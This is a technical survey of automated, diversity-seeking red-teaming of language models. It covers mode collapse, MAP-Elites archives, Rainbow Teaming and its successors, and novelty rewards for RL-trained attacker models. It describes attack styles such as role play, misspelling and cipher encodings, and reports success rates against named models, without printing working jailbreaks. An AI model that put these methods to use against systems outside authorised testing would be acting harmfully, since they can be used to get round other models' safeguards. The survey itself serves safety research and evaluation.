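# Diversity-Seeking Automated Red-Teaming and the Problem of Input Coverage

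## The problem that diverse red-teaming tries to solve

Red-teaming a language model means attacking it to find inputs that make it misbehave, for example by leaking private data, giving instructions for a crime or obeying a command hidden in a web page. Developers can then fix the weaknesses. Human testers did all of this work at first and still do much of it. In automated red-teaming, a program, usually another language model, writes the attacks and can try many more than human testers can. The large laboratories now build such systems. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model trained to find vulnerabilities in the company's other models before wider deployment. Anthropic announced a system named Anvil in November 2026, according to a Chinese news report, 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026).

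MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) describes the aim of red-teaming as finding as many different ways to break a system as possible. An automated attacker does not seek variety by default. It can produce ten thousand successful attacks that all exploit one weakness, and a developer who only counts successes will not notice. Diversity-seeking methods steer the search towards many kinds of failure, either by sorting attacks into a grid and filling its cells or by rewarding the attacker for novelty. Researchers often describe the result as better "coverage" of the possible attacks. Whether that is right depends on how many possible attacks there are and on what "coverage" means.

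### Attacker, target and judge

Most automated red-teaming follows the same loop. The attacker writes a test prompt, the target (the model under test) answers it, and a judge decides whether the answer counts as a failure. The judge may be a person, a classifier, a language model with scoring instructions, or a short script that checks for something like a phone number. In an adaptive search, the attacker uses the verdict to shape the next prompt. A campaign is one such search, from a fresh start to its stopping point.

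The usual summary of a campaign is its attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of stored prompts, that the judge counts as failures of the target. Publications use different denominators for this rate. In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) ran 2,000 rounds of search to fill a grid of 100 prompts and reported a success rate of about 92% against two Llama models. That figure covers only the 100 prompts the search kept and does not measure how many attempts worked during the search. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) count the share of attack goals that the attacker achieved. In some of their tests, the attacker had up to five turns of conversation to achieve each goal.

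The number of tries per goal can change an attack's measured success rate more than the attack's quality does. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) calculate the effect in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. If a prompt has a chance p of producing a failure each time someone sends it, the chance of at least one failure in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1% and K at 392, the number of tries in one published comparison, the chance is 98%. The researchers also sent 160 nominally harmful requests, with no jailbreak added, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model. An earlier evaluation had recorded a 31% success rate on these requests with one try each. With 50 tries each and a setting that makes replies more random, they measured 83%, although the two evaluations' judges were not identical.

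Judges also make mistakes, and these do not simply average out. Suppose the true success rate is α. The rate that the judge reports will then be, on average,

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real failures that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two targets that both have a true rate of 50%. A judge that is right 80% of the time on each of them can still report 60% for one and 46% for the other. Imperfect agreement of about this order is normal. In a check of 100 prompts and replies, Samvelyan and colleagues found that their two automated judges agreed with people 81% and 78% of the time, while people agreed with each other 83% of the time.

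### How large the input space is

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A prompt of exactly 100 tokens is roughly a paragraph. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each of the 100 positions can hold any of 10^5 tokens, so there are (10^5)^100, or 10^500, possible prompts of that length.

Search budgets are far smaller than this. The first large automated study used half a million test questions. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) re-analysed three training runs that allowed up to 110,592 attacks in total. 智东西 reports that in one test Anvil needed only 435 requests to find its first substantial information leak, while human experts needed about 102,200. One million distinct queries would cover a fraction of 10^-494 of the possible prompts. Faster hardware would not solve this, because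 even a million prompts a second for ten billion years comes to about 3 × 10^23.

Nearly all of these strings are gibberish, but even if only ten of the 100,000 tokens made sense at each position, 10^100 prompts would remain. The count also leaves out longer prompts, conversations of several turns, and the documents and web pages that an agent reads. Testing each prompt once would not be enough either, because most targets generate text partly at random and may refuse a request once and comply the next time.

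Trying every string is impossible, so diverse red-teaming aims to find every *kind* of failure instead. This may be possible because target models tend to treat similar prompts similarly, so testing one prompt gives some information about others like it. But it requires a rule for deciding when two failures are the same kind, and some way of knowing how many kinds there are.

### Perez et al. and mode collapse

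The modern form of the method comes from *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). Perez, Huang and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, used one language model to write questions for a chatbot built on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, and a smaller model to judge whether the replies were offensive. In the simplest version, the attacking model was not trained to attack and only continued a list of questions to ask someone. Half a million of these questions drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time, which gave 18,444 failures without any handwritten tests. The method also covered inputs that human testers had not tried. Of the 100 phrases most strongly associated with offensive replies, 37 did not appear in an existing dataset of human attacks on chatbots.

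They then trained the attacker. The most aggressive version used reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earn a reward, with the offensiveness of the chatbot's reply as the reward. The share of questions that drew an offensive reply rose from 3.7% to over 40%. But 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had found one hypothetical question that worked and kept producing variations of it.

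Mode collapse is the tendency of a trained attacker to repeat one or a few successful attacks. The cause is the training objective, expected reward, which is the average success of the attacker's prompts, weighted by how often it writes each one. This average can't exceed the success of the best prompt, so an attacker that always writes that prompt already earns the maximum. If a thousand other prompts work equally well, writing them too earns nothing extra. *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) explains that once the attacker finds a few effective prompts, training reinforces them and the attacker overlooks alternatives that are just as effective.

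Perez and colleagues knew of this risk and added a penalty for drifting too far from the attacker's starting distribution. A strong penalty preserves variety, but it does so by keeping the attacker close to a model that was never good at attacking. Hong and colleagues found that this significantly reduced the attacker's effectiveness.

*Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) listed mode collapse as a known difficulty, and newer training methods have not removed it. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft trained attackers that achieved 90% or more of their goals against GPT-4.1, but their method tended to settle on a narrow set of framings. Choosing individual tokens more randomly did little to diversify its strategies. In *Active Attacks* (2025), sample prompts from several trained attackers fall into a single category of harm, even where the reward included a bonus for novelty.

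Tava examined where in the training loop the narrowing starts. In every round, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests and was rewarded only for success. A target that learns to refuse some attacks leaves fewer that work, so to test whether this caused the narrowing, one run kept the target fixed while another trained it alongside the attacker. Diversity was measured as the average distance between numerical representations of the attacks, with the untrained attacker's set at 1. By round 12, it had fallen to 0.50 with the fixed target but only to 0.89 with the learning one. By round 24, the values were 0.52 and 0.55, so training the target had delayed the narrowing but not prevented it. From the first round on, successful attacks were more similar to each other than the attacks as a whole were, which suggests that the success-only reward was the source.

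By the last rounds of these two runs, at least 80% of the attacks began with the same four-word opening. Attacks with other openings still succeeded about half the time, compared with roughly 60% for the most common one. The attacker had therefore almost stopped using many attacks that worked. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because there was only one run per condition, and a diversity measure based on shared word sequences showed no comparable decline.

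Attacks need to be effective as well as varied, since even random text is very varied. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) says that automated attackers often either repeat known strategies or produce novel attacks that do not work.

### Two uses for the results

Developers use the failures they find in two ways, and incomplete coverage matters much more for one of them.

One use of the attacks is to train the target to respond properly to them. Each new kind of attack helps, even if others remain undiscovered. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that OpenAI has trained every release since GPT-5.3 on GPT-Red's attacks. One type of attack that fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time now succeeds less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection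 attacks* (2025) describes similar work on a browser agent already in public use, where the company searches for exploits and patches them as it finds them.

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) argues that a repetitive attacker gives the target a narrower range of failures to learn from. When Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a target against their stronger attacker, the success rate of one standard set of harmful requests fell from 18.8% to 4.7%, but the rate for a separate collection of jailbreaks fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. They suggest that the attacker's narrowness may explain the smaller drop, but they did not test this.

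The other use is as evidence that the target is safe, and for this purpose the failures that the search missed are the ones that count. Imagine a campaign that finds 40 kinds of failure. If 50 kinds exist, the developer has most of them, and if 5,000 exist, hardly any. The 40 are equally good training data in both cases, while the case for releasing the model is quite different. The list of 40 does not reveal which case is the real one. (How often each kind turned up does carry some information about the missing mass, the probability that the next input from the same source belongs to a kind not yet seen.)

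Chouldechova and colleagues draw a related distinction between red-teaming as an "existence proof", which produces examples of bad behaviour, and red-teaming as measurement. One successful attack proves that the target can fail, but a search that finds nothing proves much less. Perez and colleagues wrote in 2022 that if no test case drew a harmful reply, that would be evidence of low risk on the distribution of cases tested. They did not claim that the method could find every serious oversight.

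The failures a search misses also depend heavily on who is searching. On one set of scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of cases and human red-teamers in 13%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. In Anthropic's biosecurity tests, 智东西 reports, Anvil found a more severe jailbreak than human testers had in 23 of 24 combinations, so the human results understated what an attacker could do. Automated results can also understate this. Help Net Security reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's own direct prompt injections, but a different attacker may succeed more often.

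### What "coverage" can be a share of

Coverage is a proportion, so any claim about it needs a denominator. At least five are in use or available:

- Possible strings: the share of all prompts up to some length that the search has tried.
- Cells of a chosen grid: the share of combinations of, say, risk category and attack style for which the search has stored a prompt or, more strictly, a successful attack.
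- Combinations of listed factors: the share of all pairs or triples of values, such as a language together with a topic, that occur in at least one test.
- Probability under a distribution of inputs: the share of what the target will actually receive, from ordinary users and real attackers, that belongs to kinds the search has examined.
- Existing failure modes: the share of all the kinds of failure the target has, under a stated rule for grouping them, that the search has found at least once.

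The arithmetic above rules out measuring coverage against all possible strings. Coverage of a grid or list of factors is easy to measure because the testers chose the entries, but for the same reason a full score may reflect the list more than the target. A developer deciding on a release would most like to know about the input distribution and the existing failure modes, but nobody has a complete list of a model's failure modes, and future inputs will include attacks that people have not invented yet. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* compares the search for failures to looking for a vaguely described needle in a haystack full of different needles.

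Authors do not always say which denominator they mean. Samvelyan and colleagues write about covering the space of attacks, but their method fills a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles. Hong and colleagues mean all the prompts that draw unwanted replies from the target. They cannot count these prompts, and they measure progress by how little the attacks resemble one another. Both searches found more varied failures than the methods they were compared with. It is an open question which of these five proportions, if any, a diverse search lets us estimate.

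## Archives of attacks: quality-diversity search

The ten-by-ten grid that Samvelyan and colleagues filled comes from quality-diversity search, a family of algorithms from evolutionary computation. Evolutionary algorithms repeatedly alter candidate solutions and keep the better ones, usually to find the single best solution. Quality-diversity search instead looks for the best solution of each type, and the user defines the types beforehand.

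Two functions define the task. A fitness function f gives each candidate x a number for how good it is, and a descriptor function d lists the features by which the user wants to sort candidates. For a robot design, the fitness could be speed and the descriptor could be height and weight. For an attack prompt, the fitness could be the judge's estimate that the target's reply is harmful, and the descriptor could be the prompt's risk category and attack style. For each descriptor value z, the aim is to

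maximise f(x) over all x with d(x) = z.

Features such as height can take infinitely many values, so in practice the user divides the possible descriptors into a finite number of niches. Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, define the task as finding the highest quality within every niche, and treat all niches as equally important. The search should not abandon a niche even if its best solution is poor. This suits red-teaming, where a developer also wants to know about attack styles that rarely work. But the search doesn't account for how often each type of attack occurs in real use, unless the user builds that into the fitness function.

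### How MAP-Elites works

Most archive-based red-teaming builds on MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, developed with robots and small neural networks in mind. The user cuts each feature into categories or intervals, and every combination becomes one cell of a grid, the archive. An "elite" is the best solution found so far for its cell. The algorithm then runs as follows:

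1. Generate some random solutions, measure the fitness and descriptor of each, and put each in its cell. If several belong in the same cell, keep the fittest.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a randomly altered copy of its elite.
3. Measure the copy's fitness and descriptor.
4. If the copy's cell is empty or holds a less fit solution, store the copy there. Otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out or the archive meets some goal, such as a given share of filled cells.

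A toy example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose there are two risk categories, fraud and privacy, and two attack styles, role play and misspelling, which makes four cells. Fitness is a harm score from 0 to 1. The search starts with two random prompts, A and B, then makes four altered copies.

| New prompt | Parent | Cell | Score | Result | Cells filled | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
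| A | none | fraud, role play | 0.3 | stored | 1 | 0.3 |
| B | none | fraud, role play | 0.6 | replaces A | 1 | 0.6 |
| C | B | privacy, role play | 0.2 | stored | 2 | 0.8 |
| D | C | privacy, misspelling | 0.7 | stored | 3 | 1.5 |
| E | D | privacy, role play | 0.4 | replaces C | 3 | 1.7 |
| F | B | fraud, role play | 0.5 | discarded | 3 | 1.7 |

MAP-Elites kept C, which scored 0.2, because its cell was empty, and C became the parent of D, the strongest prompt. A search for the single best prompt would have discarded C because B already had 0.6. Researchers call solutions like C stepping stones.

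Mouret and Clune found signs of this in an experiment where they evolved small neural networks to recognise patterns and sorted them by two features of their wiring. Most elites had parents in nearby cells, but the full lineages of four final networks stretched across large parts of the grid. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites also found better top performers than an evolutionary algorithm that selected only for performance. The researchers described their data as preliminary.

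This breadth can leave individual cells with weaker solutions. On a second task, designing simulated soft robots, MAP-Elites filled far more cells than two competing algorithms. In the cells that each algorithm filled, however, the competitors came closer to the best known performance. They had concentrated on very few cells, while MAP-Elites had spread the same number of tests over many times more. A weak entry in an archive may therefore reflect how few tests the search ran in that cell.

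### Cell coverage and QD-score

The simplest summary of an archive is its cell coverage:

cell coverage = (cells that hold a solution) ÷ (cells that could hold one).

The filled cells are easy to count, but the number that could be filled is often unknown. Mouret and Clune note that a cell may stay empty because no solution has those features, just as physical laws may rule out a robot of a certain height and weight, or because the search failed to find one that exists. They did not know how many cells could be filled, so they divided each run's count by the number of cells filled by at least one run of any algorithm in the experiment. A run scores 100% if it fills all of those cells, and a cell that every run missed is not counted. Red-teaming researchers usually divide by all the cells in the grid, which counts impossible cells as misses.

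In the toy run, coverage is 3/4. If a score of 0.5 or more counts as a successful attack, only the cells of B and D pass the stricter test, and strict coverage is 2/4. When each cell holds at most one prompt, the two versions are linked by the success rate of the stored prompts:

strict coverage = cell coverage × attack success rate.

Here that is 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2. In the strict version, a cell without a successful attack may also mean either that the target resists all attacks of that type or that this search was too weak to find one.

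Pugh and colleagues introduced a measure called the QD-score, which combines breadth with quality. In its usual form, it adds up the fitness of the elites:

QD-score = Σ f(x_c), summed over all filled cells c, where x_c is the elite in cell c.

The toy archive has a QD-score of 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.7. Four prompts scoring 0.425 each would fill the whole grid and give the same total, though none would be a successful attack. The QD-score is therefore hard to interpret alone.

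Both measures also depend on how the user draws the grid. Merging the two attack styles in the toy example would raise coverage from 75% to 100% and lower the QD-score to 1.3 for the same prompts. Kent, Branke and Mouret (2022) proposed scores that avoid "artificial discretisation" of the descriptors, but the red-teaming studies below mostly report success rates.

The grid also limits what the search can record. Mouret and Clune note as a drawback that MAP-Elites cannot add new types of cell during a run. If the search finds a kind of attack that nobody listed, that attack can enter the archive only under an existing label, where it competes with the prompt already there.

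### Rainbow Teaming

Samvelyan and colleagues, at Meta and two British universities, adapted MAP-Elites to language models in 2024. In their method, Rainbow Teaming, the solutions are prompts, and a language model called the mutator alters them. In the main experiment, the risk categories included criminal planning and self-harm, and the attack styles included role play and appeals to authority. To start, a model wrote prompts for the risk categories and rewrote them in the attack styles.

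Each round begins with two choices. The program draws a parent prompt at random from the archive, and it picks a different cell for the new prompt, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak. The mutator, a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters, then rewrites the parent twice, first to fit the new risk category and then to fit the new attack style. A role play about planning a crime might become a misspelled request about fraud. A filter drops the new prompt if its wording is too close to its parent's, which happened about 24% of the time. (Without the filter, the success rate rose to 99%, but the prompts became much more alike.)

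If the new prompt passes, the target answers it. A judge, also Llama 2 70B, decides whether this answer or the target's answer to the prompt already in the cell is more unsafe. The judge repeats the comparison several times, swapping the order of the answers because language models can favour an answer for its position. If the judge picks the new prompt's answer in most of the comparisons, the new prompt replaces the old one.

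The researchers had two reasons for comparing answers in pairs instead of scoring them one by one. Language models agree with people more often when they compare answers than when they grade them. A score with a fixed maximum also stops being useful once the prompts in a cell reach it, whereas a comparison can still find a better prompt.

MAP-Elites alters a solution and then measures which cell it belongs to, whereas Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell first and asks the mutator for a prompt that fits. This avoids classifier errors, keeps the search from missing whole categories and directs effort to weak cells. But nothing in the search loop checks that the prompt fits its cell, so a prompt in the "role play" cell may not use role play. This method also fills the whole grid easily, so the useful measure is how many cells hold a successful attack, rather than how many are filled.

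The success rate was 92% against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and because all 100 cells held a prompt, this is also the strict coverage. Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, two less robust models of the time, failed on 98% of the prompts in their archives. The larger 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2 were no safer, with success rates of 90% or more. GPT-4 was the main judge and counted any unsafe answer, whatever the cell's risk category. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, counted only answers that violated the category on the cell's label. On 300 prompts from three further archives against Llama 2-chat 7B, the success rate was 92% when judged by GPT-4 and 95% when judged by Llama Guard, so answers in the wrong category do not explain the high figure.

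In another test, the researchers replaced the broad risk categories with 100 specific harmful requests from a public benchmark, JailbreakBench. They used ten prompts for each request, and a prompt succeeded if any of four replies was harmful. When Llama Guard classified the replies, Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 41 of the requests. PAIR, an earlier method that refines prompts for one request at a time, succeeded on 11 with the same mutator and twice as many prompts. Under the benchmark's own classifier, Rainbow Teaming succeeded on only 7 requests and PAIR on 1.

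### What the search gains from its archive

To learn what made the search succeed, Samvelyan and colleagues disabled parts of it. In one version, the mutator did not use the archive and wrote each prompt from scratch for its risk category before adding the attack style. In another, it used prompts from the archive but kept every new prompt in its parent's cell, so the 100 cells became 100 separate searches. Against Llama 2-chat 7B, the full method had a higher success rate than either version. Reusing earlier prompts therefore helps, and moving them between cells works better than refining them within one cell.

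Reusing old solutions also helped in a search for trivia questions that Llama 2-chat 7B answers wrongly. The archive sorted questions by topic, question word and length. The full search filled 97% of the cells with a mean fitness of 0.91, compared with 90% and 0.79 for a version that wrote every question from scratch. The gaps in the weaker archive were mostly among short questions, which the question-writing model apparently seldom produced from scratch.

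These results support using an archive to find attacks efficiently, but the 92 successful cells may not represent 92 different failure modes. Rainbow Teaming works partly because an attack on one topic often works on another after small changes, so several cells may contain attacks that exploit the same weakness in different wording. The researchers acknowledge that their categories overlap and that nearly identical prompts could fill many cells, which is why they added the similarity filter.

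Meta used Rainbow Teaming to evaluate and improve the safety of the Llama 3 models, according to Samvelyan's doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024).

### Changes to memory, scoring and storage

Several later methods keep the grid of risk categories and attack styles but search it differently. *Ruby Teaming* (Toh, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2024) gives each cell a memory. When a new prompt wins its cell, another language model writes a short critique of how well the prompt drew harmful answers in the intended category. The mutator receives the cell's last three winning prompts and their critiques when it writes the next one. In tests against Llama 2-chat 7B, Ruby Teaming had a success rate of 74%, compared with 54% for the researchers' own version of Rainbow Teaming. A longer memory did not always help. After 1,000 rounds, the success rate was 62% with two remembered prompts,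 65% with three and 49% with four.

The memory that Toh and colleagues describe as a third dimension of the archive does not sort prompts by any new feature, so the grid still had 110 cells, from 11 risk categories and 10 attack styles. Successful attacks were spread more evenly across the risk categories than with Rainbow Teaming, although in one category neither the memory nor the critiques produced any.

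The researchers also asked GPT-4 to write variations on their 81 successful prompts, and 61% of the 271 new prompts worked. An archive makes it easy to produce more examples, but variations on stored prompts do not by themselves add new types of attack.

Ferret, which Pala and colleagues published in the same year, scores candidate prompts to decide which to keep. Dang, Ngo and Hy (2025), in *RainbowPlus*, regard Ferret and Ruby Teaming as small improvements in efficiency and diversity, and they change both the scoring and the archive. In RainbowPlus, the mutator writes a batch of candidates for the chosen cell, and a filter removes those that are too alike. The judge then looks at each answer separately and gives the probability that it is unsafe. The cell keeps every prompt whose probability exceeds a threshold:

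G[z] ← G[z] ∪ {x′ : f(x′) > η},

where G[z] is the set of prompts in cell z, x′ is a new candidate, f(x′) is the judge's probability and η is the threshold, which the researchers set at 0.6. New prompts no longer push old ones out, so a cell can hold several different attacks. Scoring each answer once is also cheaper than comparing it with everything already in the cell.

With Ministral 8B as the target, RainbowPlus collected 10,418 distinct prompts on average, where Rainbow Teaming kept 100. Prompts count as distinct if their wording differs at all, and the larger archive holds about 100 prompts per cell without covering more cells. On one set of starting prompts, RainbowPlus reached a success rate of 95.55%, compared with 54.36% for Rainbow Teaming, but its figure covers only the best prompt in each cell, not the full collection. The researchers also measured diversity on this reduced version,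 because measuring the full collection would have taken too much computation, and found roughly the same variety as in Rainbow Teaming's archive.

Dang and colleagues also compared RainbowPlus with nine other attack methods on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, using 12 target models. RainbowPlus had an average success rate of 81.1%, 3.9 percentage points above the strongest rival, and its search took 1.45 hours, compared with 13.5 for that rival. Compared with Rainbow Teaming, it was faster on two of four targets and slower on the other two. RainbowPlus used a small version of Llama Guard 3 as the judge during its search, and a larger version decided which attacks had succeeded in the comparison with Rainbow Teaming. The two versions probably share some errors, which could favour prompts that exploit them.

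Rainbow Teaming did much worse in both of these studies than in its original tests. Dang and colleagues recorded a success rate of only 2.84% on one combination of target and starting prompts. Toh and colleagues say they could not exactly reproduce the original results, mainly because their mutator had 7 billion parameters and the original had 70 billion. The RainbowPlus experiments used a mutator with only 3 billion. The targets, judges and starting prompts also differed, so the mutator may not explain the whole gap. But when Toh and colleagues attacked the same Llama 2 model as the original study, a little over half of their stored prompts succeeded, compared with 92% in the original. A developer who ran only the weaker search would have missed many cells that a stronger attacker could fill, and those cells would have looked safe.

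### Evolving strategies instead of sentences

In these methods, the mutator can write anything, so a prompt may not match its label. Mitra (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, instead evolves a short description of the attack. The description specifies a main strategy, a way of encoding the text, a persona and sometimes a secondary strategy. A program then uses templates to turn the description into a prompt. The search alters an attack by swapping one of these parts, for example replacing plain text with a simple cipher. The labels for strategy and encoding are therefore correct by construction, and a safety team can easily see what each attack does. However, the search can find only attacks that the templates can express.

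The archive has 216 cells, one for each combination of six strategies, six encodings and six ranges of prompt length. The search allowed 30 generations of 30 attacks for most targets, all built around one generic harmful request. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash were each vulnerable to certain combinations of framing and encoding, although not the same ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave ambiguous replies throughout. Every attack on it that reached the archive scored 0.4, so the scores gave no basis for choosing which attacks to develop. Devstral-small-2, a small coding model without dedicated safety training, complied under all six strategies.

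The search filled 36 of the 216 cells, or 16.7%, and stopped filling new ones after about 20 generations. Mitra takes this as a sign that the budget was large enough for such a compact space. It could also mean that most of the other 180 cells are impossible to fill. The templates and the single fixed request leave little room for prompts to vary in length, and if each of the 36 combinations of strategy and encoding came in only one length, the search could fill only 36 cells. The coverage figure alone does not show whether the search ran out of cells it could fill or stalled early.

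The scoring is also uncertain. A program looked for stock refusal phrases, and a manual check of 50 replies suggested that it misclassified about 12% of them, mostly by treating ambiguous replies as refusals. Mitra describes the judge as giving scores of 0, 0.4 or 1, but the best results for two of the targets are 0.8, a value that appears only in a list of settings. The differences between models are suggestive, but the exact scores deserve little weight.

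### Groups without a grid

All the methods so far depend on a list of types written before the search began. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) studies a search that instead forms groups, or "species", from the prompts themselves and updates them as new prompts arrive. The search normally takes two parents from the same group, but when progress stalls, it takes one from each of three groups. It stops using a group that has gone seven generations without improvement.

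This requires a measure of how different two prompts are, and the researchers tried two. The first uses a model that turns each prompt into a list of 384 numbers, called an embedding, so that prompts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The distance is (1 − cos θ)/2, where θ is the angle between the two lists. The alternative uses a model that judges whether one text implies another. For prompts p and q, the distance is

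1 − ½ [P(p implies q) + P(q implies p)],

which is small only if the model thinks that each prompt implies the other.

They also tried two ways of forming groups. In leader–follower grouping, the highest-scoring prompt in each group is its leader, and a new prompt joins the nearest leader's group if the distance between them is below a threshold. Density-based grouping, which uses incremental DBSCAN, connects prompts that have enough close neighbours and merges groups that touch. This can produce chains, where A and C end up in the same group because both are close to B, even though they have little in common with each other.

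The researchers applied all four combinations to the same 3,139 prompts with a distance threshold of 0.10. To check the results, they traced each prompt back to its starting topic, compared it with the starting prompts using another embedding model, and reviewed doubtful cases by hand.

| Distance | Grouping | Groups | Prompts in no group | Largest group's share of grouped prompts | Off-topic members |
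|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Leader–follower | 356 | 30% | 6% | 0.14% |
| Embedding | Density-based | 167 | 25% | 14% | 1.7% |
| Implication | Leader–follower | 463 | 50% | 2% | 6.6% |
| Implication | Density-based | 10 | 39% | 96% | 80.6% |

The same prompts form anywhere from 10 to 463 groups. The 10-group result is clearly poor, since one group contained almost all the prompts and most of its members were off topic. The other three combinations produced mostly coherent groups, but their counts still differ by a factor of almost three, and the data don't determine which is right. Both distances also compare only the text of the prompts, which may not show whether two prompts exploit the same weakness in the target.

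Shelar and Desell then ran complete searches, with Llama 3.1 8B as both the attacker and the target. Each search started from the same 50 prompts and tested 2,000, and they repeated each set-up ten times. An OpenAI moderation model scored the answers from 0 to 1. For the 50 best prompts of each run, the median score was 0.80 with density-based grouping under either distance. It was 0.69 for embeddings and 0.63 for implication with leader–follower grouping, and 0.60 without groups. However, runs of the same set-up varied so much that the 95% intervals for the difference between the two grouping methods include zero under both distances.

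The top prompts became more alike as the search went on, whichever method formed the groups. The implication version of density-based grouping typically ended with two groups, one of which held nearly all the grouped prompts. It still tied for the highest score, so the number of groups was a poor guide to how well the search had worked. Topic coverage differed much more. Among prompts that scored above 0.9, the embedding version had 21 groups covering 20 topics. The implication version had 70 ungrouped prompts covering only seven topics, and 34 of those prompts were associated with one of the starting prompts.

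Without a grid, a search can form a new group when it finds an attack that nobody anticipated, which MAP-Elites cannot do. But cell coverage then has no denominator, because there is no predefined list of groups to find.

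## Attacker models rewarded for novelty

In the searches described so far, the language model that writes the prompts never changes, and the variety comes from the archive or the groups. The other main approach is to train this model, the attacker, so that it can write new attacks without further search. The variety of these attacks depends on what the training rewards.

### How reinforcement learning trains an attacker

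An attacker model π assigns a probability π(x) to every possible prompt x. In each round of training, the target answers the attacker's prompts, and the judge gives each answer y a score R(y), such as the probability that it is toxic. An algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts the attacker so that prompts with above-average scores become more likely and the rest less likely. PPO limits how much each update can change the attacker.

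With success as the only reward, this process leads to the mode collapse described earlier.

Most methods, like that of Perez and colleagues, also subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, π_ref, which is usually the attacker before training:

maximise E[R(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(x)/π_ref(x)) over the attacker's prompts. It is zero if the two models are identical and grows as the attacker writes more prompts that the reference model would rarely write. It serves mainly to keep the prompts readable.

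The solution to this problem has a known form:

π*(x) ∝ π_ref(x) × exp(R(x)/β),

where R(x) is the average score of the target's answers to x. In theory, then, the best attacker still writes every prompt that the reference model might write. In practice, the result depends heavily on β. Hong and colleagues set it to 0.001. At that value, a prompt that scores 0.90 gains e^10, or about 22,000, times as much probability as one that scores 0.89, relative to the reference model. The slightly weaker prompt all but disappears. If β is 0.1, the two prompts gain almost equally, but success in general then counts for much less. Suppose that one in a million of the reference model's prompts scores 0.9 and the rest score 0. The best attacker would write the successful prompts less than 1% of the time.

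The penalty also does not depend on what the attacker has already written, so a prompt receives the same reward the thousandth time it appears as the first.

### Curiosity-driven red-teaming

Hong and colleagues added rewards that shrink as the attacker repeats itself. They took the idea from research on exploration, in which a robot or game-playing program earns extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Their attacker maximises the average of

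R(y) − β log(π(x)/π_ref(x)) − λ_E log π(x) + λ_W B_W(x) + λ_M B_M(x).

The terms are:

- Success, R(y): the judge's probability that the target's answer is toxic.
- Divergence penalty, with weight β = 0.001: the cost of leaving the reference model.
- Entropy bonus, with weight λ_E = 0.01: a reward for randomness, which is larger for prompts that the attacker was unlikely to write.
- Novelty of wording, B_W, with weight 1: minus the prompt's self-BLEU score, which measures how many short word sequences it shares with earlier prompts.
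- Novelty of meaning, B_M, with weight 1: minus the similarity between the prompt's embedding and those of earlier prompts.

When the target was a chatbot, the researchers also penalised gibberish.

The following example uses invented numbers. Prompt A is a strong attack that the attacker already writes once in ten attempts. Prompt B is a somewhat weaker attack, unlike anything in the history, that the attacker would write only once in a million attempts. The reference model would write A once in 10^9 attempts and B once in 10^10.

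| Term | A: strong, repeated | B: weaker, new |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Divergence penalty | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Entropy bonus | +0.02 | +0.14 |
| Novelty of wording | −0.90 | −0.20 |
| Novelty of meaning | −0.60 | −0.30 |
| Total | −0.55 | +0.43 |

With only success and the divergence penalty, A would score 0.93 and B 0.79. The other terms give B a much higher score than A, so training makes the attacker more likely to produce B. As the attacker repeats B, B's novelty falls and other prompts begin to score higher.

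By the same arithmetic, a harmless prompt with a success score of 0.05 and novelty terms of −0.10 each would total −0.15 before the two small terms, which also beats A. The risk is that the attacker can get a higher reward for a new prompt that fails than for an old one that succeeds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the novelty weights need tuning so that they do not dominate the objective, and that the right values may depend on the model and task.

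The attacker was GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, which was very small even then. In one task, it added a few words to the opening of a film review, and the target, another GPT-2 model, continued the text. In the other, it wrote instructions for two chatbots, a version of GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Dolly. Three baselines used the same attacker: one without further training, one given examples of successful prompts, and one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. A fourth, from *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, rewarded variety in the target's answers.

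On film reviews, the curiosity-driven attacker succeeded about as often as the other trained attackers, but its prompts were clearly more varied. Against the chatbots, it had more successes and more variety. The attacker rewarded for varied answers tended to find similar prompts that drew different answers, so it mattered whether the novelty reward measured prompts or answers.

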